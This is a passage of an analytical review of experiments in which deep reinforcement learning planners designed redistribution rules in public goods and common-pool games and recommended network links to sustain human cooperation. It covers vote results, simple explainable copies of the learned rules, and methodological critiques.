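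This rule is an odd result of training with self-interested players, since they also stop contributing when it doesn't pay. The reason may be that they stop too readily. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, which the designer competed against in training, a self-interested richer player soon learns to keep her coins, but real richer players went on contributing. A designer trained with self-interested players may have learned to do without the richer player's contributions, whereas one trained with imitation models had more to lose by driving her away.

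This is the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found in Overcooked, where the agent trained without human data did best. But their agent practised with 96 partners of very different abilities, while the self-interested players here all followed the same simple learning procedure. A more varied set of players might have produced a better rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later mechanism for the same game that learned to encourage contributions from simulated players and then worked with people too. So a mechanism may not need data on how people play to get them to contribute, though winning their votes is a different goal.

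### Sixty-one human referees

In the fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues had the learned rule compete with people. They recruited 61 people who had played an earlier version of the game and trained them as referees for up to an hour. The trainees took a quiz, refereed three ten-round games with simulated players, and found out after each game how many votes they had won. They then refereed a game with four real players, whose endowments were 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 for every vote.

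The researchers recruited 244 players, who each played one game under a human referee and one under the learned rule. The article reports that 62.4% voted for the learned rule (p < 0.001). The figure shows 138 of 219 votes (63.0%), with fewer votes than players because some dropped out before voting. The learned rule received 113 of 163 votes from poorer players and 25 of 56 from richer players, who slightly favoured the human referees.

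A program can divide the fund instantly, and players might have liked it just for saving them time. To prevent this, the researchers delayed the learned rule's decisions by amounts drawn from human response times in a pilot. The learned rule ended up slower than the human referees, averaging 40 seconds a round compared with their 33. A human referee's speed had no significant relationship with the votes they received.

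In this experiment, the researchers also counted votes from groups that someone had left, which provides a small check on whether dropouts distort the votes. They had discarded those games in the earlier experiments, which could make a rule look popular if people quit because they disliked it. The learned rule's share was 62.2% in the complete groups alone, so including the incomplete groups made little difference.

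Human referees responded less than the learned rule to what players contributed. They seldom gave the richer player a very low payout, and they did not reward the poorer players enough for contributing most of the little they had. Unlike the learned rule, the referees could remember earlier rounds and punish repeated free riding. But they had practised on three full games and a short refresher, while the learned rule had trained on millions of games.

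The learned rule's win over human referees is weaker evidence of superhuman policymaking than it sounds. With the same endowments, the human-devised liberal egalitarian rule came within a few votes of tying the learned rule. A human referee who applied that rule with a calculator would probably have done about as well. The referees who lost were improvising each round, with about four sliders to set and little time to think. In a fairer contest, referees would write down a formula beforehand and a computer would apply it. If their formulas did much better than they had done in person, the learned rule's advantage would lie largely in its consistency.

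### Majorities and minorities

A rule trained to win votes may serve the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call the "tyranny of the majority". They argue that it is less serious in their game because the minority is the richer player, much as the rich are a minority in most societies. They also suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective, similar to those many countries have in law.

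The reply is reasonable for this game, but the method itself does not protect the richer player. Most richer players would have preferred the libertarian rule, and the poorer players outvoted them. The richer player avoided worse treatment because the others needed her money.

A poor minority has much less to withhold. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. A designer that neglects the fourth player risks losing one vote and at most 2 coins a round in contributions, and can spend what it saves on the other three. The final experiments always had either one richer player and three poorer ones or four equals, so they cannot show how a rule trained for votes would treat that fourth player. The pilot recordings did include 300 games with endowments of 10, 9, 8 and 3, which would have been a good starting point for testing this.

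### What the voters didn't know

Participants had to work out each rule by playing under it, whereas voters in an election usually choose between policies described to them. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes behave differently when they learn about their options from a description, especially if the options are risky. They add that some AI-designed rules may be impossible to put into words, and that the results would probably depend on the wording.

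But they also say that this rule can be put into words. They could have told half the groups, for example, that the referee pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute and pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than half. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that people quickly learned under the rule that contributing earns them more. If that is partly why people voted for it, explaining both rules in advance should reduce its lead.

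In the questions after the vote, participants called the learned rule more "transparent or predictable" than the strict egalitarian rule, which is strange, because an equal split is simpler. Perhaps they were thinking of their own payouts, which under an equal split depend mostly on what three strangers put in. Someone who contributes everything may still get very little back.

Participants also did not know whether a referee was a person or a program. The researchers accept that people might have preferred the human referees if they had known, although they cite evidence that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for a person. Hiding this information was sensible because it kept feelings about AI from affecting how people judged the payouts, but it leaves open whether they would accept the same payouts from a system they knew was automated, as they would have to if anyone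 used such a rule openly.

The researchers recruited the voters, who were online workers in the UK and the US, over about eight months. People elsewhere may think differently about inequality and free riding, so the same training might produce a different rule there. The researchers recorded no personal information, which protected participants' privacy but makes it impossible to check whether, for example, conservatives and socialists voted differently. Tacchetti and colleagues later suggested either seeking out the people a policy affects or selecting representatives at random, as some citizens' assemblies do.

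### Is it democratic?

Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as a way to discover policies and say that elected people should decide whether to adopt them. They deny that their results support "AI government". They also think that training on votes spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing the system's goal. This is only partly true, because the researchers still chose the voters, the rival rules and the formula for simulated votes, each of which could affect which rule wins.

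Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name. They call the method essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the policy most people like. They draw on several political theorists:

- Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders, whom the people elect and then leave to govern.
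- Robert Dahl emphasised the groups and organisations through which people press their interests.
- Jürgen Habermas and other theorists of deliberative democracy want citizens to persuade one another by argument, which may change what they want.
- Chantal Mouffe holds that politics also involves conflicts of power and identity that cannot always be resolved.

They worry that calling such research democratic could help make rule by experts and algorithms acceptable. They argue that if only a few companies have the necessary data and computing power, the result would be closer to oligarchy.

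The objection doesn't change the vote counts, and a name other than "Democratic AI" would answer part of it. The lack of deliberation is a deeper problem. The four strangers in each group interact only through their contributions. If they could talk, a player might accept a low payout after hearing the reason for it, or might persuade the others that a rule is unfair to her. Letting half the groups talk before they vote would show how much this matters.

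Several of the original researchers have since accepted much of this criticism. Tacchetti and colleagues cite it and write that systems trained on votes reward "only a limited version of democracy", which leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. They also raise a problem that the 2022 article did not discuss. People who know that a system will learn from their behaviour may try to influence what it learns. For example, richer players could hold back their coins while researchers are recording games, so that the designer learns to pay them more. The voting procedure gives people no reason to misreport which referee they prefer, but it does not prevent them from manipulating the recorded games in this way.

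Tacchetti and colleagues hope language models will help people deliberate as well as vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes one attempt, the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built in 2024. It writes statements meant to express common ground between people who disagree, and participants endorsed these more than statements by human mediators. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the outcomes the system achieved, such as approval and agreement, were also used to judge its success.

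The researchers trained the Democratic AI rule to win votes and then judged it mainly by the votes it won. They also measured the group's surplus and how equally it was shared, and reported that the rule struck a good balance between the two. But calling that balance good requires deciding how much surplus to give up for more equality, and the vote was supposed to settle that.

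## A learned rule for sustaining a common pool, and its simple copy

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a social planner to maximise a group's total earnings, regardless of how evenly the players shared them or whether they liked the rule. Several of the researchers had worked on Democratic AI, where players received new coins every round regardless of what had happened earlier. In the new game, everything came from a common pool that the group could exhaust.

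### A pool that refills if people return enough

The pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner divides some or all of it among four players, and each player decides how much of her offer to keep and returns the rest. She earns what she keeps. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which never holds more than 200. If the pool falls to zero, it cannot recover.

If the planner splits a full pool equally, each player gets 50 units. If each then returns 35.7 and keeps 14.3, the pool receives 4 × 35.7 × 1.4 = 200 units and is full again. Players who repeat this for 40 rounds earn about 571 units each. The pool stays the same size whenever players return 1/1.4, or 71.4%, of what they receive. If all four keep everything in the first round, each earns 50 units and the game ends.

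Participants saw the pool as a field of flowers and the planner as its "manager". In a sample screen from the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), two players return nothing, one returns 14 units and one returns 28. Those 42 units grow to 58.8, so the field loses more than two-thirds of its flowers in one round, and the two players who returned nothing are ahead.

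Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation, emphasised the ways people organise themselves to protect a shared resource. Koster and colleagues prevented this by not letting players talk, vote or punish one another, so only the division of the pool could encourage them to return more. Players did not know that the games lasted 40 rounds. Their pay depended on what they had earned up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them little reason to grab everything late in the game.

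### Equal shares and proportional shares

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules that mix two ways of dividing the pool. The offer to player *i* is

*e*ᵢ = *w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*ᵢ/*C*,

where *R* is the size of the pool, *c*ᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round and *C* is what all four returned. In the first round, everyone gets the same.

At *w* = 1 the shares are always equal. A returned unit grows to 1.4, but the players split it four ways, so the person who returned it gets back only 0.35. This is the dilemma of the public goods game, except that free riding also shrinks the pool in every later round.

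At *w* = 0 the shares are proportional to what players returned. As long as the pool is below its limit, each unit a player returns comes back to that player as 1.4 units, so nobody benefits from what others return. But a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, and is then permanently excluded because she has nothing to return. Exclusion can also be gradual. If a player keeps half of each offer, her offers shrink by 30% a round, from 50 units to less than 1 after eleven rounds. She is then excluded too, because players can return only whole units.

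A half-and-half mixture (*w* = 0.5) doesn't solve the problem, because a player who returns one unit gets only 0.875 units back. A player gets back more than they return only if *w* is below about 0.38.

A planner rewarded for total earnings has no obvious incentive to prevent three of the four players from dropping out. One player alone with a full pool can return 142.9 units and keep 57.1 every round, the same total that four cooperating players keep between them. On this point, Koster and colleagues quote the line "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend" from an economics book.

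### Training the planner

The researchers began with recordings of 537 games, 303 played under random or hand-written rules and 234 under an early version of the planner. They used these recordings to train recurrent networks to predict how much a player would return, given the four current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool. A network picks the most likely of ten ranges, from 0–10% of the offer up to 90–100%, and then draws a random amount within it.

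The researchers kept four saved versions as their imitation models. They selected for high earnings under the hand-written rules and low earnings under the random one when the models played in groups, rather than for accuracy in predicting people's choices.

Like the designer in the Democratic AI study, the planner is a graph network that treats all players alike. It also has a memory of the game so far and can leave part of the pool undivided. Its reward was the surplus, here the total the four players kept over 40 rounds. The researchers trained it on batches of 256 simulated games and selected the saved version that produced the highest simulated surplus. A planner without memory was only slightly less effective.

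### The first experiment

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 35% or 55% |

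The last figure is uncertain because the article reports that 65% of the planner's 40 games lasted and that "55% of these" still had all four players. "These" could mean the 26 games that lasted, which gives about 14 games (35% of all 40), or it could mean all 40 games, which gives 22. Only the second reading gives a whole number. On either reading, the planner kept more full groups going than any of the hand-written rules did.

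The equal and mixed rules have low Gini coefficients mainly because their pools tended to collapse, leaving everyone with little. The proportional rule had the highest surplus of the three. Koster and colleagues report that the planner's surplus was about 150% higher than the proportional rule's (p = 0.001), with significantly less inequality. But results varied a lot from group to group. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen game under the planner had a higher surplus than a randomly chosen game under the proportional rule about 71% of the time.

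The researchers discarded about 10% of the study's games because a player dropped out. Players shut out by the proportional rule had nothing left to do and may have dropped out more often. If so, the published comparison makes that rule look better than it was.

### What the planner did

The planner shared the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. To check that it was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false readings of the pool in simulated games. When the reading was 90% too low, the planner divided its offers about as unequally as the proportional rule did. It divided them more equally when the reading was too high.

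It also often shut players out, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which punish a selfish move and soon go back to cooperating.

They also suggest that the planner coaxed people into returning more. Under the proportional rule, a player's offer depends on what she returned in the previous round. Under the planner, the offer was most closely related to what she returned later in the same round. But nobody can return more than she has received, so larger offers would go with larger returns even if generosity had no effect on people. The proportion returned would be a better measure of coaxing than the amount.

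The planner lowered inequality even though its reward did not include equality. The preprint's simulations suggest that keeping everyone in the game may have been more profitable. When only one player was left, she tended to return more than the pool could hold, and the excess was lost. Under the planner, with all four players active, returns were close to the ideal 71.4%. This explanation would fit the results with people, where the more equal of the planner's surviving games tended to have a higher surplus (*r* = −0.5 between surplus and Gini).

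### The simple copy

The researchers then tried to capture the planner's behaviour in a rule they could explain to players. They kept the earlier formula but let the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)*ᵏ*.

The researchers tried about a hundred values of *k* with the imitation models, and *k* = 22 gave the highest surplus. With an exponent that high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

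| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

When the pool holds less than about 169 units, a player who returned nothing is offered less than 1 unit and stays shut out. Koster and colleagues explain that players who come back need enough to take part properly. With an exponent of 1, a player could re-enter when the pool held only 40 units, but would be offered 2 units.

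How long the copy excludes a free rider, however, depends on whether the other players return more than they need to keep the pool steady, so its penalties are not brief by design. Suppose all four players start with 50 units and one keeps everything, while the others return 35.7 each. The pool falls to 150. In the next round the free rider gets almost nothing, and the other three still get about 50 each. If they go on returning 71.4%, the pool stays at 150 and she never comes back. If they return 80% instead, the pool grows to 168 and then to about 187, and after two rounds without a usable offer she receives about 11 units. Players in the experiments evidently often did return more than they needed to, since most exclusions under the copy were short, as they were under the planner.

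### The copy against the planner

In the second experiment, 40 groups each played under the proportional rule, the copy and the original planner. This time the researchers described the manager to the players beforehand. The copy and the planner both produced a higher surplus than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly. Players' earnings were more equal under the copy than under either of the other two.

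The planner's lead over the proportional rule was about as large as before, with a higher surplus in about 69% of random pairs of games, compared with 71% earlier. So the failure of proportional sharing in the first experiment wasn't simply due to players not having worked out how it operated.

For the third experiment, Koster and colleagues fitted new imitation models to 990 games, including games under the copy and the first planner, and used these models to train a second planner. They then compared this planner with the copy, using 80 groups for each, twice as many as before. The second planner produced a higher surplus (p < 0.05), and the copy produced lower inequality (p < 0.001). By the same conversion as before, the planner's game had the higher surplus in about 61% of random pairs, and the copy's game was more equal in about 76%. With only 40 groups per rule, the second experiment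 would have missed a surplus lead this small more than half the time, so it doesn't show that the first planner and the copy were equally good.

Neither result shows that one rule is better overall. In the preprint's simulations, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the second planner's reward. As they increased the penalty, earnings became more equal and the surplus fell. Training a planner only on total earnings is equivalent to using a penalty of zero.

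The fourth experiment tested whether the planner's success depended on the players being inexperienced. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half under the second planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The planner's groups earned more in all three games. Their surplus grew from the first game to the third (p = 0.005), while the surplus of the proportional groups fell (p = 0.016).

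*How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most participants struggled to learn to act sustainably, even with partners who were willing to cooperate. This makes the improvement under the planner more impressive.

The decline under the proportional rule is harder to interpret because those players had received extra instructions. They were told that the field could last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but that a single player could do better by keeping more. This is true only in the short run, since keeping more soon reduces a player's own offers under this rule, but it may have tempted some people to keep more. The researchers also didn't include the copy, so nobody knows whether groups under it would have improved with experience too.

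### Did people prefer the simpler rule?

After the second and third experiments, participants rated their agreement with eight statements about the manager. They rated the copy as fairer than the planner, easier to understand, and better at encouraging people to contribute. They were also more willing to play with it again. Koster and colleagues conclude that players "unequivocally preferred" the copy, even though groups had earned more under the second planner.

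Each participant rated only the manager they had just played with, so no one compared the two. Their answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences. Unlike the Democratic AI study, the common-pool experiments did not include a paid vote.

The larger problem is that the researchers described the copy and the planner differently beforehand. Participants who played under the copy read that when the field was full, the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone, and when it was sparse, more to those who had reinvested most. Participants who played under the planner were told only its goal, that "all players make the maximum amount of money possible". The researchers deliberately made this description less informative. It is not surprising that people found the explained rule easier to understand, and this may also account for their other ratings.

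The description of the planner may even have lowered players' opinion of it. Players who read that the manager wants everyone to earn as much as possible, then receive nothing for three rounds, have reason to feel misled, while those shut out by the copy know why. According to the preprint, the planners also sometimes shut out people who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the copy did not do. These players would probably have found the planner unfair even with a better explanation.

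The difference in inequality could also explain the difference in ratings. A group can earn more in total without most of its members earning more, and a group's fourth-richest player may have done better under the copy. Koster and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check whether the ratings still differ between participants who earned similar amounts and were shut out equally often.

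A new experiment could fairly easily separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its explanation. The sentence about the planner's goal is also true of the copy, because the researchers chose the copy's exponent to maximise players' earnings. Everyone under the planner and half the groups under the copy could read that sentence, while the other half read the full explanation. If people who knew only the copy's goal still rated it above the planner, they would be responding to how it divided the pool. If the advantage disappeared, the explanation would account for most of it.

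The same problem affects the comparison of earnings. All the groups that played under the copy had read the explanation, and knowing that a sparse field favours those who reinvest may have led them to return more. The planner had done well in the first experiment without any description. However, the imitation models were trained on data from people who received no explanations and still predicted the copy's results well, which suggests that the explanation did not change behaviour much.

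Someone choosing a rule may not need to know which part people liked. Designers can explain the copy in three sentences but can't do the same for the planner, and Tacchetti and colleagues argue that transparency makes policies more legitimate. The experiments support choosing an explained, more equal rule over an unexplained one that earns slightly more, but they don't show that people would prefer the copy for its own sake.

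### How exact were the imitation models?

Koster and colleagues write that their simulated players "performed almost exactly like real human players". For each rule, they plotted results from people over the simulated ones, comparing the surplus, the Gini coefficient, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. They describe the overlap as striking "without exception". The models also predicted that the copy would perform about as well as the first planner, although the copy was not part of their training.

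This is a better record than simulated partners had in Hanabi or simulated voters had in the Democratic AI study. But the claim rests mainly on how the plots look. Koster and colleagues do not report how far the predicted averages were from the observed ones, or how that gap compares with the difference between two samples of people playing under the same rule. Similar group outcomes also do not show that the models predicted individuals, because one model might return too much and another too little, leaving the pool about right.

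The copy was not a very demanding test of an unseen rule either, because the training games included many mixtures of equal and proportional shares, and the copy is one of these mixtures at any moment. It differs only in how the mixture changes with the pool. The learned planner was less like the hand-written rules, but the recordings already contained 234 games with its prototype.

It probably helped that each choice is a single number and that a small error in what someone returns barely changes the size of the pool. It probably also helped that the hand-written rules in the recordings ranged from fully equal to fully proportional, so the recordings included groups that flourished as well as groups that collapsed.

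Imitation can work much less well in other games. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), models that copied human Hanabi players scored zero in every game when two of them played together. When they played with a trained agent, they kept the conventions that people share with such agents but lost patterns specific to people. Small errors do much more damage in Hanabi than in the common-pool game.

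Koster and colleagues suggest that their models could in theory predict the success of "any new mechanism". Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are more cautious, warning that imitation models miss the point at which a whole group moves from one stable pattern to another. Their example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people owned one. A common pool can also shift suddenly, and the recordings used to train Koster's models included such shifts. But a new rule that led people to take turns free riding might create a pattern that none of the recordings contain.

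Some of the study's predictions go well beyond what it tested on people. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. People had played for only 40 rounds, and nobody knows whether they would behave the same way in round 200. The planner also did well in simulations with larger pools and faster growth, but the researchers did not test these conditions on people. The models also predict that the planner only delays the collapse in most groups.

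### The copy as a teacher

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, used the copy to help train another planner. In their simulations, 50 individuals sit in a network, each at the centre of a small pool shared with their neighbours. An individual either contributes or does not, and tends to imitate neighbours who are doing better. Anyone who becomes too poor can no longer contribute.

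The planner's reward was the population's average wealth. Without guidance, it failed in all eight training runs, with only about 5% of individuals still contributing at the end. The researchers then let simple rules control some of the early games and at first trained the planner to imitate them. When the rules were equal and proportional sharing, about 61% of individuals contributed on average, but no run passed the researchers' threshold of 90%. When they added the pool-dependent copy as a third rule, seven of the eight runs passed. The planner stopped imitating the rules halfway through training, so the copy mainly helped early on, when one bad division of the pools can cause a collapse that is hard to reverse.

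Oin and colleagues then simplified their planner into a weighted mixture of equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving units with the individual at the centre of each pool. The weights depend on the neighbourhood's wealth and that individual's number of neighbours. On new networks and over much longer games, this simplified rule was more reliable than the neural network it came from, which did worse on two of the four kinds of network.

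The individuals in the study follow a fixed formula, and there were no human participants. Nobody has asked people whether they would accept a rule that gives them less because they have more neighbours.

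## Recommending links between people to keep cooperation going

In the simulations of Oin and colleagues, the network stayed fixed and the planner divided the resources. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) instead trained a social planner to recommend which human players should be linked to each other. The players could refuse its recommendations, and it had no control over their money.

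### The network game

Sixteen players form a network in which each is linked to some of the others, their neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, every player either cooperates with all of their neighbours or defects against all of them. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10, while defecting costs and gives nothing.

Suppose a player has three neighbours who all cooperate. She receives 0.30 from them whatever she does. If she cooperates, she pays 0.15 and ends the round with a gain of 0.15. If she defects, she keeps the full 0.30. More generally, a player with *n* neighbours, *k* of whom cooperate, earns

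0.10*k* − 0.05*n* by cooperating and 0.10*k* by defecting.

Defecting therefore earns an extra 0.05 per neighbour in that round, and a cooperator loses money if fewer than half of her neighbours cooperate. But a link between two cooperators earns each of them 0.05 a round, so the group does best when everyone cooperates and is linked to everyone else.

After each round, the planner uses the network and the latest choices to recommend links to make or break. Players accept or reject these recommendations before the next round begins. They do not know how many rounds there will be. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and paid them an average of $11.79 for about 26 minutes.

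### Separating cooperators from defectors

Most earlier work tried to keep defectors away from cooperators. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts describe the usual reasoning that people who can choose their partners will reward other cooperators and exclude defectors.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots to support this process. They recruited 1,024 people, in 64 groups of 16, to play a 30-round game with the same payoffs, in dollars. The bots followed hand-written rules. In most conditions, every participant started with one bot among their neighbours. Each row of the table covers eight groups. In the last three rows, the bots always cooperated and offered their human neighbour a chance to change a link with another person.

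| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only played the game, by always cooperating or by copying their neighbour's last move, did not stop the decline.

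The rise from 60.4% to 79.4% probably overstates the effect of cutting links. Participants made their first choices before the bots had offered them anything, so these groups started low by chance (the average across conditions was 68.2%), and some of the rise may be a return to the average. Still, they finished about 11 points above that average and at more than twice the level of the groups without bots.

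Bots failed when they offered everyone, including defectors, new links to cooperators and never helped anyone to leave a neighbour. In a second experiment, a single bot with five links dropped neighbours who defected and linked to cooperators instead. It then offered these cooperators a chance to drop a defecting neighbour or, if they had none, to link to another cooperator. Cooperation rose in these groups too, even though more than half of the bot's interventions were eventually offers of new links.

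### Simulated players without an interest in money

McKee and colleagues first ran groups under three simple planners and used the results to build simulated players. From the second round on, a simulated player cooperates with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*n* + *β*₂*k* + *β*₃*k*/*n* + *θ*))).

As before, *n* is the number of neighbours and *k* is how many of them cooperate. The *β* values are the same for everyone, while *θ* is a player's disposition to cooperate, drawn at random from a bell curve. A player's first choice follows a similar formula that uses only *θ*. The probability of accepting a recommendation takes one of four values, depending on whether the planner recommends making or breaking the link and whether the other player has just cooperated.

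These models are much simpler than the recurrent networks that Koster and colleagues fitted to their players. They have no memory of earlier rounds, and their formula doesn't include players' earnings.

The planner is a graph network that receives the links between players and their latest choices. It has no memory, so it cannot distinguish someone who has defected once from someone who always defects, except by their positions in the network of players. Its reward combined the players' capital with a measure of how good its recommendations were. The researchers trained 30 versions from different random starting points, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds. The versions learned similar strategies, and the researchers chose one to test on people.

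### Cooperation in the human groups

The random planner suggested changing 30% of all possible links each round. The clustering planner, modelled on the work of Shirado and Christakis, suggested cutting links between cooperators and defectors, then linking cooperators to each other, and added a few random changes.

| Planner | Groups | Participants | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
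| None (static network) | 11 | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 208 | 57.0% |
| Clustering | 11 | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned | 13 | 208 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across the four conditions and rose over the game only under the learned planner (p = 0.007). The differences between the learned planner and the other three conditions were all significant (p < 0.001). The analysis allowed for repeated choices by the same person and for similarities within a group. Groups under the learned planner also had little inequality and relatively high earnings.

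The rates and counts that McKee and colleagues report work out to about 35 recommendations a round for the learned planner, compared with 36 for the random one. The learned planner therefore did not succeed by making more recommendations.

The comparison with clustering is less conclusive. The clustering planner ended at 61.2% cooperation, but the bots it imitated had reached 79.4% in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the bots also cooperated with the participants, who played twice as many rounds and were recruited through a different website. The learned planner beat one version of clustering, but nobody has compared it directly with the bots.

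### How the planner treated defectors

The table shows how often the learned planner recommended a change when it had the chance.

| Latest choices of the two players | Link them, if unlinked | Separate them, if linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

In the first four rounds, the planner often suggested linking defectors to cooperators, averaging 1.4 such suggestions per defector per round. The average fell to 0.9 in the last four rounds, while suggestions to cut these links became more common.

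The resulting networks had a densely connected core and a sparser periphery. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. The defectors at the periphery were linked mostly to cooperators and had few links to each other. The clustering planner, by contrast, left defectors linked to other defectors more often than expected by chance.

The defectors' neighbourhoods, which McKee and colleagues call small, were small only compared with the cooperators'. Judging from the counts of linked and unlinked pairs, a defector had about nine neighbours on average over all rounds, seven or eight of whom cooperated. A cooperator had about twelve, ten of whom cooperated. The gap grew to about six neighbours by the last round.

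This strategy makes sense given how people behave in such networks. Shirado and Christakis had found that people were less likely to cooperate the more neighbours they had, and more likely to cooperate the more of those neighbours cooperated. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* attributes the effect of size to "social loafing", the feeling that one's own contribution makes little difference in a large group. A simpler explanation here is that cooperating costs more with more neighbours, 0.45 with nine compared with 0.15 with three. Moving a defector into a smaller neighbourhood therefore makes it cheaper for her to start cooperating.

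This leniency costs cooperators 0.05 a round for each link to a defector, and they get nothing back from that link. The average cooperator had about two such links.

### A simple rule did as well

McKee and colleagues wrote an "encouragement" rule that imitates the planner using only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups with 224 people, cooperation rose about as much as it had under the neural network. As with the simple copy of the common-pool planner, an explicit rule captured the useful part of what the network had learned.

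Experiments with two more planners tested whether the learned planner worked just by creating many links. One, used in 12 groups, roughly matched the learned planner's density without considering anyone's choices, and cooperation declined. The other, used in 13 groups, aimed for as many links as possible. Its network was denser than the learned planner's, and cooperation fell even faster. This fits the payoffs, because each extra link makes defecting more tempting.

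The studies show that the encouragement rule is sufficient to keep cooperation going and that density alone is not. McKee and colleagues conclude that this supports an encouraging approach to defectors, but the leniency towards defectors might contribute little. The rule also links cooperators to each other and separates defectors from each other, and the two failed planners dropped all of this at once. Researchers could test the leniency separately by keeping the rest of the rule and recommending cuts to links between cooperators and defectors 72.2% of the time from the first round. If cooperation held up just as well, the early leniency would be unnecessary.

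### Why cooperate when defecting pays better?

In the earlier work, exclusion was supposed to make defecting unprofitable. Defectors did gradually lose their advantage with the clustering planner, but with the learned planner, cooperation increased even though defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators.

Based on the average neighbourhoods, a defector earned an estimated 0.75 a round and a cooperator about 0.40. If the average defector had cooperated with the same neighbours, she would have earned only about 0.30 that round.

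A simulated player that maximized only its earnings in the current round would always defect in this game. Many models of cooperation in networks instead assume that individuals copy others who earn more. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) uses such a model to calculate how many bots a network should contain, and finds that cooperation peaks at an intermediate share of bots. If people in the McKee game had mainly copied the highest earners around them, defection should have spread.

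Training did not push the learned planner to make defecting unprofitable, because its simulated players responded to their neighbours and not to money. The planner therefore learned to influence them by changing who their neighbours were. A planner trained with self-interested simulated players would have had to make cooperation profitable, perhaps by excluding defectors. Koster and colleagues trained a planner of this kind for comparison in the Democratic AI study, but McKee and colleagues did not.

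The participants could still have been acting out of self-interest. The averages combine people who defected once with people who defected throughout. Someone with twelve cooperating neighbours who defects for one round earns 1.20 before the planner can react, which raises the defectors' average. Someone who keeps defecting may lose links and earn much less. A far-sighted selfish player might therefore cooperate most of the time. McKee and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could compare the total earnings of occasional and persistent defectors.

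They suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform probably played a part. Mistaken expectations may also have contributed. *Homo cooperans*, an article published by the Frankfurt School in 2026, describes a global study in which people systematically underestimated how willing others were to cooperate. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), 69% of more than 100,000 participants cooperated at a cost to themselves, but participants guessed that only 47% of their fellow citizens would. Someone with such low expectations might defect to avoid being exploited, then change her mind after a few rounds among cooperators.

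One way to separate these motives would be to sort people by how egoistic or prosocial they are before the game. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) did this and placed the two types in separate or mixed networks. If the encouragement rule also worked in groups of only egoists, fairness could hardly be the main reason.

### What it means that players could refuse

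The planner could only give advice, so its success depended on people following it. They must often have followed it, since about 87% of pairs of cooperators were linked at any time and several groups ended up with every possible link. McKee and colleagues treat decisions to accept or reject a recommendation as revealed preferences.

Accepting a link shows only that a participant wanted that neighbour at that moment. Each participant played under one planner, so nobody could compare it with another, and participants didn't vote on whether to have one. Being able to refuse links also does little for a defector whom the planner no longer recommends to anyone. McKee and colleagues suggest that future studies could let people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether. That choice would come closer to showing whether people accept the planner.

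### Later experiments with people

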